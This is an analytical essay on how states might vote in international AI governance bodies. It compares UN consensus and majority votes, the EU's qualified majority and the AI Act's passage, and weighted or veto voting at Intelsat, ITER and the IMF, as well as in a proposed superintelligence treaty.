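The vote in November 2026 went very differently. Russia put a draft resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and in which every member state sits. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea were co-sponsors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing states together to discuss non-military AI for development, and it also dealt with support for the Panel and the Dialogue. In a press release of 25 November, the UN gave the result as 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. (Kommersant has 42 abstentions.)

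EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the reasons each side gave. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no.

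Russia answered that the draft did not duplicate existing processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Kommersant that the supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real part in making the rules. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates they had already given to the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second Dialogue. Its concern was reasonable, since the 2025 resolution funds both bodies only from existing UN resources and leaves travel support to voluntary donations.

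Excluding abstentions, 58% of the votes were in favour. That is enough for a simple majority, but the draft would have failed under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 91 votes. More states opposed the draft or abstained than supported it. The Assembly was due to consider it in December, and even if adopted, the draft will be only a recommendation.

One vote is limited evidence of a split over AI. Division had become normal in the committee, which took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved that day, including one on sand and dust storms. Governments may also have been voting on Russia as much as on AI. But the draft's wording on human rights, that states should respect and promote them throughout an AI system's life cycle, could have come from a European text, so the two sides failed to agree despite sharing quite a lot of language.

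### Whether consensus produces only vague texts

Critics of consensus say that a text everyone can accept has to be vague. Joris de Mooij makes a mild version of this argument in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). He writes that the Dialogue is legitimate because all countries take part as formal equals, but that this equality also makes it hard to get them beyond the lowest common denominator.

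The drafts of the 2025 resolution show this happening. The third draft, published in June, would have had the President of the Assembly appoint two diplomats to lead consultations on a resolution about AI governance. The fourth draft, three weeks later, dropped this plan, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In the adopted version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue instead consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The third draft also made explicit that the resolution excluded military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

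Simple arithmetic shows when this loss is worth accepting. Suppose we could score the strictness of an AI rule from 0 to 10. Everyone would accept a rule of strictness c, and a majority would adopt a stricter one, m, which only its supporters follow. If the supporters host a share p of the world's advanced AI development, the stricter rule achieves more when

m × p > c, or p > c / m.

If c is 2 and m is 6, the supporters must host more than a third of advanced development. A majority that included neither the United States nor China would fall far short of that, however many states it had. If the outvoted states complied, p would be 1 and the majority rule would be much better, so the comparison depends heavily on whether they comply.

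This calculation assumes that a universal rule of strictness 2 has some value, which may not be true for some risks. If a safety test is so lenient that every dangerous model passes, applying it in all countries does no good and might do harm by reassuring people. A weak text that everyone accepts is useful for sharing information or training officials, but it may be worth nothing for stopping a dangerous release.

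Defenders of consensus can reply more convincingly that the rule does not make every clause vague. The 2025 resolution specifies the number of experts, their terms, the limits on nationality and the cities where the Dialogue will meet, but it is vague about what states must do because they disagree about that. Majority voting in the Assembly has not solved this problem either. The Russian draft needed only a simple majority, yet it imposed no duties on anyone.

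A consensus text can also create a body that later works without consensus. The Panel's findings don't need government approval. The experts present their report to the Dialogue, and their co-chairs hear states' views in the Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives states no right to rewrite the text. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. The Panel has already used this freedom to conclude that the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents points to a shared security problem, which some governments might well have tried to soften. At the February meeting, the United Kingdom asked the experts to agree on how to write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Without such rules, the 40 experts could produce reports limited to what all of them accept.

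This suggests that states could require consensus only to found an AI body and set its limits, then leave the tests and findings to people who do not need every government's permission. Weak states would keep their protection on what matters most to them, how much power they hand over. But they would lose it on later decisions, and a government that foresees this may refuse to create the body.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will test how much the UN can achieve by consensus. Its co-chairs have to find common understandings among governments that recently split 79 to 57. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where states may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

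## The case for binding majority votes: the European Union

When governments in the Council of the EU reach the required majority on a law, it binds all 27 member states, including those that voted no. A majority in the UN General Assembly, by contrast, can only make recommendations. The argument for binding majority votes is that when every state has a veto, a single government can hold up a common decision to get its way on another question, as Turkey did in NATO over Libya. Without a veto, a government has to find allies who share its objection.

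The possibility of a vote also affects the talks when nobody calls one. A government with a veto can block a draft if it would rather have no rule. Without a veto, it can be outvoted, and the rule the others adopt without its help may be worse for it than a compromise. It therefore has a reason to bargain early, while the majority would still make some concessions for broader support.

Each state gives up its veto in exchange for the others giving up theirs. A state will lose some votes, which a patient government can accept, but no single neighbour can block the laws it wants.

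### How the EU passes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. Each member state nominates one commissioner, but commissioners must act for the EU as a whole and may not take instructions from their national governments. The Commission sends its draft to the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Parliament and the Council each work out their amendments, and negotiators from all three institutions then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The text becomes law once Parliament and the Council adopt it.

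The Council adopts a proposal from the Commission if at least 55% of member states (15 out of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. About 80% of EU laws pass this way, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the UN used this rule, the Russian draft on AI governance would have failed in November 2026, because its 79 supporters make up only 41% of the UN's 193 members.

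The threshold rises to 72% of states, or 20 out of 27, when the proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. The Council also normally needs unanimity to change a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes. Governments can therefore pass what the Commission wants more easily than anything else, so a minister who wants a different law has good reason to try to persuade the Commission before it starts drafting.

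### How opponents block a proposal

Any 13 states can block a proposal, because only 14 are then left to support it. A smaller group can block it if it has at least four members and represents more than 35% of the population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), of the European Parliament's research service, explain the four-member minimum as a way to make it harder for large states to join forces against a proposal. The table shows some cases, using the 2026 population shares from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025).

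| States voting no | Number | Share of EU population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 46.8% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47.0% | Blocked |
| Germany, France, Denmark, Malta | 4 | 35.1% | Blocked |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 4 | 31.6% | Passes |
| The 12 least populous states | 12 | 8.2% | Passes |
| The 13 least populous states | 13 | 9.6% | Blocked |

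Germany, France and Italy have almost half of the EU's population but cannot block a law by themselves. Malta, with 574,000 inhabitants, can provide the fourth vote they need, and may ask for something in return. Twelve small states can be outvoted, but if one more joins them they can block a law with less than a tenth of the population.

Opponents who are too few to block a decision can still ask the Council to postpone it. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, they need 55% of either the states or the population required to block, and the Council then looks for a solution that satisfies them. The population threshold is about 19% of the EU total.

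According to Destatis' *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, each state had a negotiated number of votes from 1957. The double test of states and population replaced this system only in 2014.

### Where one state can still refuse

Governments kept unanimity for some of their most sensitive subjects, including most of foreign policy, defence and tax. They also need it to change the EU's long-term budget. In December 2023 Hungary alone blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine that required such a change. The day before, the Commission had released about €10 billion in frozen EU funds to Hungary, officially because of its judicial reforms, though critics saw an attempt to buy its consent. The other 26 governments began preparing to fund the aid outside the EU budget. Hungary gave way on 1 February 2024 in return for a yearly debate on the aid and a possible review after two years.

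In October 2026 the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, proposed using majority votes more often for decisions on sanctions, tax crime and the intermediate steps of admitting new members. The Russian state outlet Vesti linked the plan to Hungary's earlier vetoes in disputes over funding for Ukraine and oil transit.

A month before, eleven governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, had told the EU's foreign policy chief in a letter that a culture of consensus should not prevent common action, "otherwise we will have legitimacy but no strength". Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reports that they also wanted members to stop linking foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes, and to make more use of "constructive abstention", which lets a state stay out of a decision without blocking it. The eleven represent 62% of the EU's population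 but only 41% of its states, so they would fall short even under the ordinary majority rule. Moving a whole area of foreign policy to majority voting would require the consent of every member state, including those whose vetoes they want to limit.

Jan Muś doubts that majority voting would solve the problem. In EUalive's *CFSP*, an analysis of the EU's common foreign and security policy, he calls the veto a symptom of lasting differences between members that political integration has not removed. If he is right, majority votes would produce more foreign policy decisions, but the outvoted members would be no more willing to carry them out.

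This division of subjects matters for AI. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a single government would have had the most power to block the law.

### The AI Act in the Council

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly as a law for the single market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states. That legal basis brought it under majority voting. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants or assessing loan applications, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with some other AI systems.

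The first draft barely covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. ChatGPT appeared a year and a half later, and in June 2023 Parliament asked for binding duties on such models. In November, France, Germany and Italy responded with a joint paper. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the three wanted codes of conduct that would bind the companies that signed them, with no sanctions at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their position to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could endanger the whole Act. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter duties for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

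Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks. It set transparency duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

The ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the deal on 2 February 2024, the day after Hungary gave way on Ukraine. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv that approval had been uncertain. France spent January looking for enough allies to win concessions or reject the text. Belgium, which was chairing the Council, told governments to take the text or leave it, and resisted French attempts to delay the vote.

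France at first had enough potential allies to block the Act. Germany and Italy shared its doubts, and Austria had objections about data protection. Together, the four states have 49% of the EU's population on the 2026 figures. But Germany's digital minister, isolated within the governing coalition, dropped the objections on 30 January, and Italy, which was chairing the G7 that year, also chose not to oppose the text. With only Austria and Slovakia, which both put concerns on record, France would have had 18% of the population. It could have blocked the Act by adding both Spain and Poland, for example, but Spain had brokered the deal.

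France voted yes and got some concessions. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* lists a regular update of the threshold for systemic risk, a mention of business secrecy in the preamble and an accompanying declaration. The French economy ministry said "we have been heard", but the binding duties that France had opposed stayed in the law.

Although the vote was unanimous, the bargaining was quite different from bargaining under a consensus rule. Under ASEAN's rule, France could have kept objecting after Germany and Italy gave up, and the others would have had to satisfy it or drop the law. In the Council, France had to choose between small concessions and defeat. This fits the claim that the prospect of a vote makes reluctant states settle.

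This is only one law, though, and other factors also weakened France's position. Bertuzzi reports that its culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and its interior ministry liked the exceptions for law enforcement, so the government was divided. Parliament had also refused to exempt the most powerful models. The large states had some influence earlier, when they needed only one small ally to be able to block the law and the Commission offered a weaker text.

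### Adoption, delay and the position in December 2026

Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, and ministers gave their final approval, again unanimously, in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and those for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of these models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If their models pose a systemic risk, they must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026.

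The high-risk duties were due to start on that same day, but few people were ready for them. The preamble of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes this to delays in the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national authorities meant to oversee them. Member states had voted unanimously for the Act, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

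The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as lifts or medical devices.

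The EU took about seven months to amend a law that had taken three years to pass. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. This speed is useful for regulating a technology that changes quickly, but it also lets the EU loosen rules quickly, so a state that accepts majority voting to get strict rules has no guarantee that they will stay strict. If changes required unanimity, any government that wanted the high-risk duties to start on time could have blocked the delay.

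In early December 2026, the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but most duties for high-risk systems were still at least a year away. The Commission was still collecting comments on a form that some users of high-risk systems will have to fill in.

### Who fills in the details

Ministers could not settle every technical question in the Act, and many of their answers would soon have been out of date. Bertuzzi counted around 20 further legal acts that the Commission would have to issue. Companies and technical experts also write some of the details.

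| Instrument | Who writes it | What governments can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, which amends or adds to parts of the law | Commission | The Council can reject it by qualified majority. Parliament can also reject it. |
| Implementing act, which sets procedures and common formats | Commission | A committee of national officials votes on the draft, usually by qualified majority. |
| Harmonised standard, which gives technical ways to comply | European standards bodies | Governments have no vote, but the Commission decides whether to recognise the standard. |
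| Code of practice, which spells out duties for general-purpose models | Independent experts, with companies and other groups | The AI Board helps to judge whether the code is adequate. |

Delegated acts are the most interesting device for anyone designing a safety threshold. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change this figure by delegated act. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Opponents in the Council need a majority to object, so a group of states large enough to block an ordinary law may be too small to stop the Commission from tightening or loosening the threshold. Governments can also revoke the power entirely, but this too requires a majority.

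Standards and codes are formally voluntary. A company that follows a recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duties, so most companies prefer following one to making their own case for compliance. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, works in a similar way. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused. The code looks rather like what France, Germany and Italy asked for in 2023, except that legal duties and fines now back it.

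The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The 2026 amendments also put the Office in charge of supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. For these systems, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

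The government of the country where the company is based cannot refuse such an inspection. The AI Office must inform the national authority, which has to help if the company resists, using the police if necessary. A national judge may have to authorise the visit, and can review whether it is arbitrary or excessive but not whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is legal. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, need the legal consent of each state they visit.

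National governments keep some influence through the AI Board, on which each has a representative. The Board advises the Commission and coordinates the national authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk duties. At its tenth meeting, in November 2026, it decided to elect its own chair for two-year terms, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A scientific panel and a forum of companies and civil society groups also give advice.

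So far, these powers have been weaker in practice than on paper. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers who want the Commission to go further by evaluating models, issuing fines and removing models from the market if needed. They point out that the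 most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### What the procedure rests on

A state that loses a vote in the Council has strong reasons to comply, and most of these come from outside the voting rule. One is that EU law overrides conflicting national law, as the Court of Justice has held since 1964. National judges apply this principle in ordinary cases, although some constitutional courts claim final authority over its limits. The Commission can also take a government that ignores an EU law to the Court, which can fine it.

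Membership also brings large economic benefits. The single market has about 450 million people, and a government that left over one lost vote would risk its companies' access to it. The EU budget is roughly 1% of members' combined national income, and much of it goes to farmers and poorer regions, so states that dislike particular laws may still benefit from membership overall. The Commission can withhold some of this money, as it did with Hungary.

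Finally, majority voting in the European Union has had time to take hold. Even among neighbours with a common court, it took about thirty years for a majority rule in a treaty to become a normal way to decide. Six states began pooling decisions on coal and steel in 1951, and the treaty of 1957 provided for majority votes. But in 1965 France boycotted the Council, partly to resist the wider use of such votes. For about two decades afterwards, governments mostly avoided outvoting a member that claimed a vital interest. They began to vote more routinely in the 1980s, when they wanted to complete the single market.

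No global body has anything comparable. The UN's International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the UN has neither a common market to protect nor a budget large enough to compensate those who lose. The United States and China could ignore a majority decision on advanced AI with few immediate consequences. Even in the EU, some of the states outvoted in 2015 on relocating refugees refused to take their share.

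A defender of the EU model can answer that the EU's market gives its majority votes some force beyond its members. Under its scope clause, the AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). American and Chinese developers thus have to follow rules on which their governments had no vote. But they can keep a model out of Europe, and the rules do not cover what they do with it elsewhere. The Commission seems to accept that its own law is not enough. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the Commission renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections of November 2026, working through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

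The better reply is that states can borrow parts of the design without the whole. For example, the technical staff of an AI body could revise the safety threshold, with each revision taking effect unless a majority of states objects. The International Civil Aviation Organization already does something similar for nearly every country. Its Council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states disapproves. Because the organisation has no common market or transfers to keep members in, it also has to let a state that cannot comply opt out by giving notice of how its rules differ. This works fairly well for aviation, since airlines need other countries to accept their aircraft. A developer of advanced AI may not need similar acceptance abroad, so an opt-out could leave the most important models outside the rule.

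The rule that at least four states must join to block a proposal would also be easy to copy. Even together, the United States and China could not block a threshold without at least two other states. Everyone else would find this attractive, but the two countries would probably not accept it. The population test would help China more than the United States, because India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, while the United States has about 4%. A test based on computing power would protect both leading AI countries much better, but it would give up the EU's principle that each citizen counts equally.

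## The case for giving leading AI powers weighted votes or vetoes

A limit on advanced AI achieves little unless it covers the few countries that can build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It also estimates that if China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

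So both governments have to be members, but either would lose little in the short term by staying out. If every state had one vote, the United States would have one of 193. Supporters of weighted votes conclude that leading powers will join only if they can block the decisions that would hurt them most. Other states would give up some equality in return for a body whose decisions the leading powers have accepted and may carry out.

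In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities and no state could have used a veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, cites the view that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which has no weighted votes.

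Leading powers do not always insist on extra votes. The IAEA gives each member one vote, and all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers belong to it. According to Forethought, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. Reserved seats may have been enough for the nuclear powers because the agency mostly inspects other countries. A limit on advanced AI would mainly bind the leading AI powers themselves, so they would probably ask for more than reserved seats.

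### Intelsat's two treaties

In 1964 the United States could have set up a global satellite telephone system alone. Forethought suggests that it gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international organisation, which became Intelsat. An annex to Intelsat's founding agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each of the 19 founders a quota that set both its share of the costs and its votes. The United States had 61%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

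Telephone traffic guided the original quotas for these votes, which people often describe as votes by usage. Under the interim treaty, the quotas then changed only when members joined, left or declined to pay for extra costs, not when actual use changed.

Members first tried to agree unanimously. If that failed, a simple majority of the votes cast settled ordinary questions, so the United States, with 61% of the votes, could win those alone. On 14 important matters, including satellite design, budgets and launches, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points, which meant a decision needed 73.5%. The other members had 39% between them, so the United States could veto these decisions but could not pass them alone.

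Canada, Australia and Japan, the only other founders outside Europe, together had exactly 8.5 points, so the United States needed at least 4 more from Europeans to reach the 12.5-point margin. If the committee failed to decide within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 on a few urgent matters: the choice of satellites for basic global coverage, and the budgets, contracts and launches for the early phases. Those three countries could supply 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay the first satellites but not stop them. Other important matters, such as the charges for using the system, still required 12.5 points.

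The interim treaty protected American control in other ways. New members could together hold at most 17% of the quotas, so their joining could not push the American share below about 50.6%. An American company, Comsat, managed the system. But the treaty required a conference on permanent arrangements, which the members hoped to have in force by January 1970.

The permanent treaty, which opened for signature in 1971 and which the United Nations Treaty Series (1981) reprints, did tie votes to usage and updated them every year. No governor on its board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. If the governors could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

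- at least four governors voted for it, with two-thirds of the votes between them; or
- all but three governors voted for it, however many votes they had.

A member with 40% could block the first way alone but needed three allies to block the second. The United States had exchanged its veto for a strong bargaining position. An assembly in which each state had one vote also considered general policy and confirmed the appointment of the Director General, who was to take over the management from Comsat, which had been doing it under contract.

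Intelsat supports the case for weighted voting because it suggests that a leading state will accept a smaller role later if the first treaty schedules a renegotiation. But a country with the best AI models can use them at home, so it has less need of partners than a country with a satellite telephone system, which is of little use without foreign stations at the other end of the call.

### ITER and the IMF

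ITER, the international fusion project, is closer to what an AI body would need, because its members include the United States, China and Russia, along with the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), requires votes to reflect members' contributions. Forethought puts the share of the vote at 45.6% for the EU, which hosts the project, and 9.1% for each of the others. The treaty contains no percentages and leaves the distribution of votes and the voting threshold to the ITER Council's rules of procedure, which members must adopt unanimously.

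The Council also uses weighted votes only when members fail to reach consensus, and members must agree unanimously on twelve of its listed powers, including choosing the Director-General, setting the total budget, changing each member's share of the costs and admitting new members. The EU's large share therefore matters mostly for routine decisions, such as the annual budget. When a simple majority is enough, the EU needs the support of just one other member. As host, the EU can also veto decisions on public health, safety, licensing and the environment. A country that hosted a shared AI data centre might well ask for a similar veto.

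The United States and China each have only a fifth of the EU's votes at ITER. They could accept this because nobody can outvote them on the questions they care about most. A government worried about being outvoted may value a veto over a short list of decisions more than a large share of votes on everything.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) combines weighted voting with a count of members. As the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* explains, an amendment to its charter must be accepted by three-fifths of members, currently 113, and by members holding 85% of the votes, a threshold that gives the United States a veto. Rich countries therefore cannot amend the charter without the support of many poorer members.

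The IMF's original charter, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required 80% of the vote to change quotas, which determine most of a member's votes. The current text, as published by Justice Canada, requires 85%. In May 2019 the United States had 16.52% of the votes, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019), enough to block a change under the current rule but not under the old one. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States lowered its share over time to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto. Anyone negotiating an AI treaty should therefore pay as much attention to the voting threshold as to each member's share of the votes.

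### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal of this kind for AI is a draft that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published in November 2025. It would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.

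Under the proposal, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspected violations and appoint the Director-General of a technical body. All its proactive decisions would require consensus, so a disagreement between the two would leave existing arrangements in place. Each could also veto the technical body's actions. The Council could invite other countries to its debates and might later admit states with particular leverage over AI.

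The exception is for emergencies, when waiting would create a security risk. The Director-General could then immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Suppose researchers found a training method that made models dangerous at 10²³ calculations. The Director-General could lower the limit that day, and the United States and China would have a month to decide whether to keep it. However, the draft also gives each of them a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and its article on the Council does not make clear whether they could use it during those 30 days. Negotiators would need to settle this, since a veto on the first day would prevent the Director-General from responding quickly.

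The proposal centralises so little because it assumes that the two governments do not trust each other. Each would check the other with its own intelligence services and inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms treaties, while the technical body would coordinate the work and maintain the common limits. The aim is to give both sides enough assurance while limiting their autonomy as little as possible and without hampering the intelligence gathering they already do. The paper also argues that the agreement will be easier to adapt if changes need the consent of only a few parties.

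If two rivals with vetoes deadlocked, as seems likely, the ban would stay in place, because neither government could loosen the limits without the other's consent. Getting both to accept the ban in the first place would be harder, and the paper concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

Deadlock could still make the limit on training less effective. An estimate cited in the paper is that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after two years without agreement a model trained at the limit could match one that would have needed nine times as many calculations at the start. The draft would restrict research to prevent this, but research is much harder to monitor than large numbers of chips.

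### Joint projects and middle powers

Governments could also build advanced AI together. Forethought's survey of voting rules, part of a series on whether and how best to develop artificial general intelligence through an international collaboration, tentatively concludes that weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies. Its main evidence is that some of them have joined organisations with weighted voting in which they have little power. The United Kingdom has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), and the Netherlands about 1%.

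This is fairly thin support, and Forethought presents it as a rough note based on about 20 hours of work. Forethought also suggests the note could be wrong because states may accept weighted votes only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in substantial sums. A joint AI project would probably meet the second condition. But a state that joins a bank with 1% of the votes takes a small risk compared with one that lets others decide who may use the world's most capable AI. A joint AI project might work better if it divided decisions as ITER does, with weighted votes on routine spending and unanimity on who gets access to the finished system.

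Middle powers, meaning influential states other than the United States and China, could start an institution without waiting for those two. They have leverage because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, the Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and the EU has a large market. The plan by Trager and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which members put up trade barriers against countries without certified oversight of AI, would suit middle powers well. The founders could set the standards by majority vote and offer the United States and China more votes, or a veto over later changes, when they joined.

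Members of such a coalition depend on the leading powers for security, trade and AI, so the United States could press them one at a time to leave. China would also object to Taiwan taking part as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the island's nuclear sites although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Who could block an AI decision

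Suppose an AI body gave out votes according to each member's share of the world's AI computing capacity. In this invented example, the United States has 60%, China 20%, the EU 8%, Japan 4%, the United Arab Emirates 3% and the United Kingdom 2%, while all other members vote as one group with 3%. The last column applies Intelsat's cap, so the United States drops to 40% and the other six share its excess equally.

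| Votes needed | Who can block alone | Who can block without the United States | Who can block alone under a 40% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | United States | Nobody | Nobody |
| 67% | United States | China and the EU together with, for example, Japan and the United Kingdom | United States |
| 85% | United States or China | China alone, or the EU with any three of the four smallest voters | United States or China |

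With a simple majority and no cap, the United States can decide everything alone. With the cap, the other members have 60% of the votes and could outvote it, which it would be unlikely to accept. With a 67% threshold, the United States has a veto but needs only the EU to pass a decision, so China gets little protection. China will therefore want a threshold above 80%. In general, a member with a share s of the votes has a veto only if the threshold is higher than 100% − s.

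At a threshold of 85%, each of the two leading powers can block a decision, and so can the other members if they vote together. A decision therefore needs the United States, China and at least one other member, which makes it about as hard to pass as under the superintelligence draft. If the threshold has to be high enough to give both rivals a veto, weighted voting adds little for tightening a limit. It could still be useful, at a lower threshold, for decisions that neither rival regards as vital.

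Computing capacity is also an awkward measure. An American company may own a data centre in the Emirates, and the treaty's drafters would have to decide which country gets the votes for it. Basing votes on capacity would also reward states for building more of it, which conflicts with the purpose of a body meant to limit AI, though it would at least give governments a reason to declare their chips, since hidden ones would earn no votes. At Intelsat, a member that used the system more got more votes but also had to invest more, which discouraged members from inflating their use. An AI body could similarly link votes to payments, as ITER does, though a rich country with no AI industry could then buy influence.

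### Domination, legitimacy and stale weights

Weighted votes make it easy for leading powers to run a body in their own interest. The superintelligence draft shows how far this could go, since inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations in any member country. Either power could stop a French or Indian project without France or India having the same power over theirs. Hatz notes that clubs of technologically advanced states risk deepening global inequality, a criticism that people also make of the nuclear regime.

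Supporters can reply that the leading powers already dominate AI, and that a treaty would at least hold them to the same training limits as everyone else. The draft's ban would apply to all countries equally, but its approval process would not. A fairer version could let the technical body approve training runs, or let a refused country appeal to a panel on which neither power has a majority.

A related worry is that the excluded majority will not see such a body as legitimate. Forethought reports that developing countries pushed back against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and associates weighted voting with lower compliance. At the UN, these countries have already outvoted the United States by 117 to 2 on a panel with no power over anyone, so they are unlikely to welcome an AI body in which their votes barely count. The Congressional Research Service warns that countries may be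 less willing to borrow from the IMF or follow its advice if they think the West dominates it. An AI body would need these same countries to report chips, admit inspectors and keep banned projects off their territory.

The usual remedy is to require two majorities. If an AI body with 193 members copied the IMF's rule for amendments, a change would need 116 states as well as 85% of the weighted votes. Poorer countries could then block changes too, but every change would be harder to make. Intelsat's assembly, with one vote per state, gave smaller members a voice without letting them hold up daily business.

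Some defenders add that organisations with weighted votes seldom use them. Forethought cites a 1980 article by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, who found that these organisations operated with the highest degree of consensus, partly because they had narrow tasks and objective criteria for decisions. Formal votes are still rare on the IMF's executive board. But members who know they would lose have little reason to ask for a vote, so the rarity of votes is not good evidence that they are content.

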